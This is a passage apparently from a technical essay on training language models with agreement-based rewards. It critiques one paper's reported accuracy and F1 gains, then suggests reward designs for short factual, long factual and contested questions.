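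The paper's headline gain of 28% is relative, from 33.6% to a peak of 43.1%. More importantly, a model that always gave the same judgment might do about as well. If the first test is a two-way check, such a model would score 50%. F1 combines precision (the share of questions put in a class that belong there) with recall (the share of questions in that class that the model finds). If the second test measures F1 for one class, as is usual, putting every question in that class gives 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7%.

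The models may have learned more about their limits, but these scores can't rule out a drift towards one judgment. Separate accuracy figures for answerable and unanswerable questions would help settle this. The paper also lists a temperature of 0 for the judgments. All eight should nearly always match at that temperature, so it is unclear how much the models could have learned from the reward.

### Choosing anchors for three kinds of question

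Nobody seems to have compared these anchors directly in agreement training, so the choice has to be based on separate experiments and the arguments for each.

For short factual questions, a developer should label a sample of questions and use Damani's reward with a strict grader. This discourages both evasion and false certainty, and lets the developer decide later how confident the model must be to answer. If there are too few labels, majority votes can supplement them, provided someone checks the pseudo-labels for hedges. Vote share is safer as a target for confidence than as a reward, and a second model can help find questions that the first consistently gets wrong.

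Long factual answers need a reward for each claim, since one answer can contain both true and false details. A supported claim could earn more points the more possibilities it rules out, and an unsupported claim could lose points. "March 1932" would then earn more than "1932" if the month is right, and lose points if it is wrong. Checking claims against evidence takes a lot of work, so a developer might check only some answers and use each claim's vote share to decide where the unchecked answers should hedge. If the starting model was already specific, a KL penalty can help keep the unchecked answers specific by limiting how much they change.

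Contested questions have no correct verdict to label, so penalties for error can apply only to the facts in a reply. Agreement on a verdict is also poor evidence that it is right. For these questions, developers should rely mainly on a reward for doing what the user asked with specific arguments. Phan and colleagues similarly paired their reward for balance with one for helpfulness. If the starting model already answers most such questions with "both sides have a point", the developer should first fine-tune it on more specific replies, then measure any KL penalty from the fine-tuned model.
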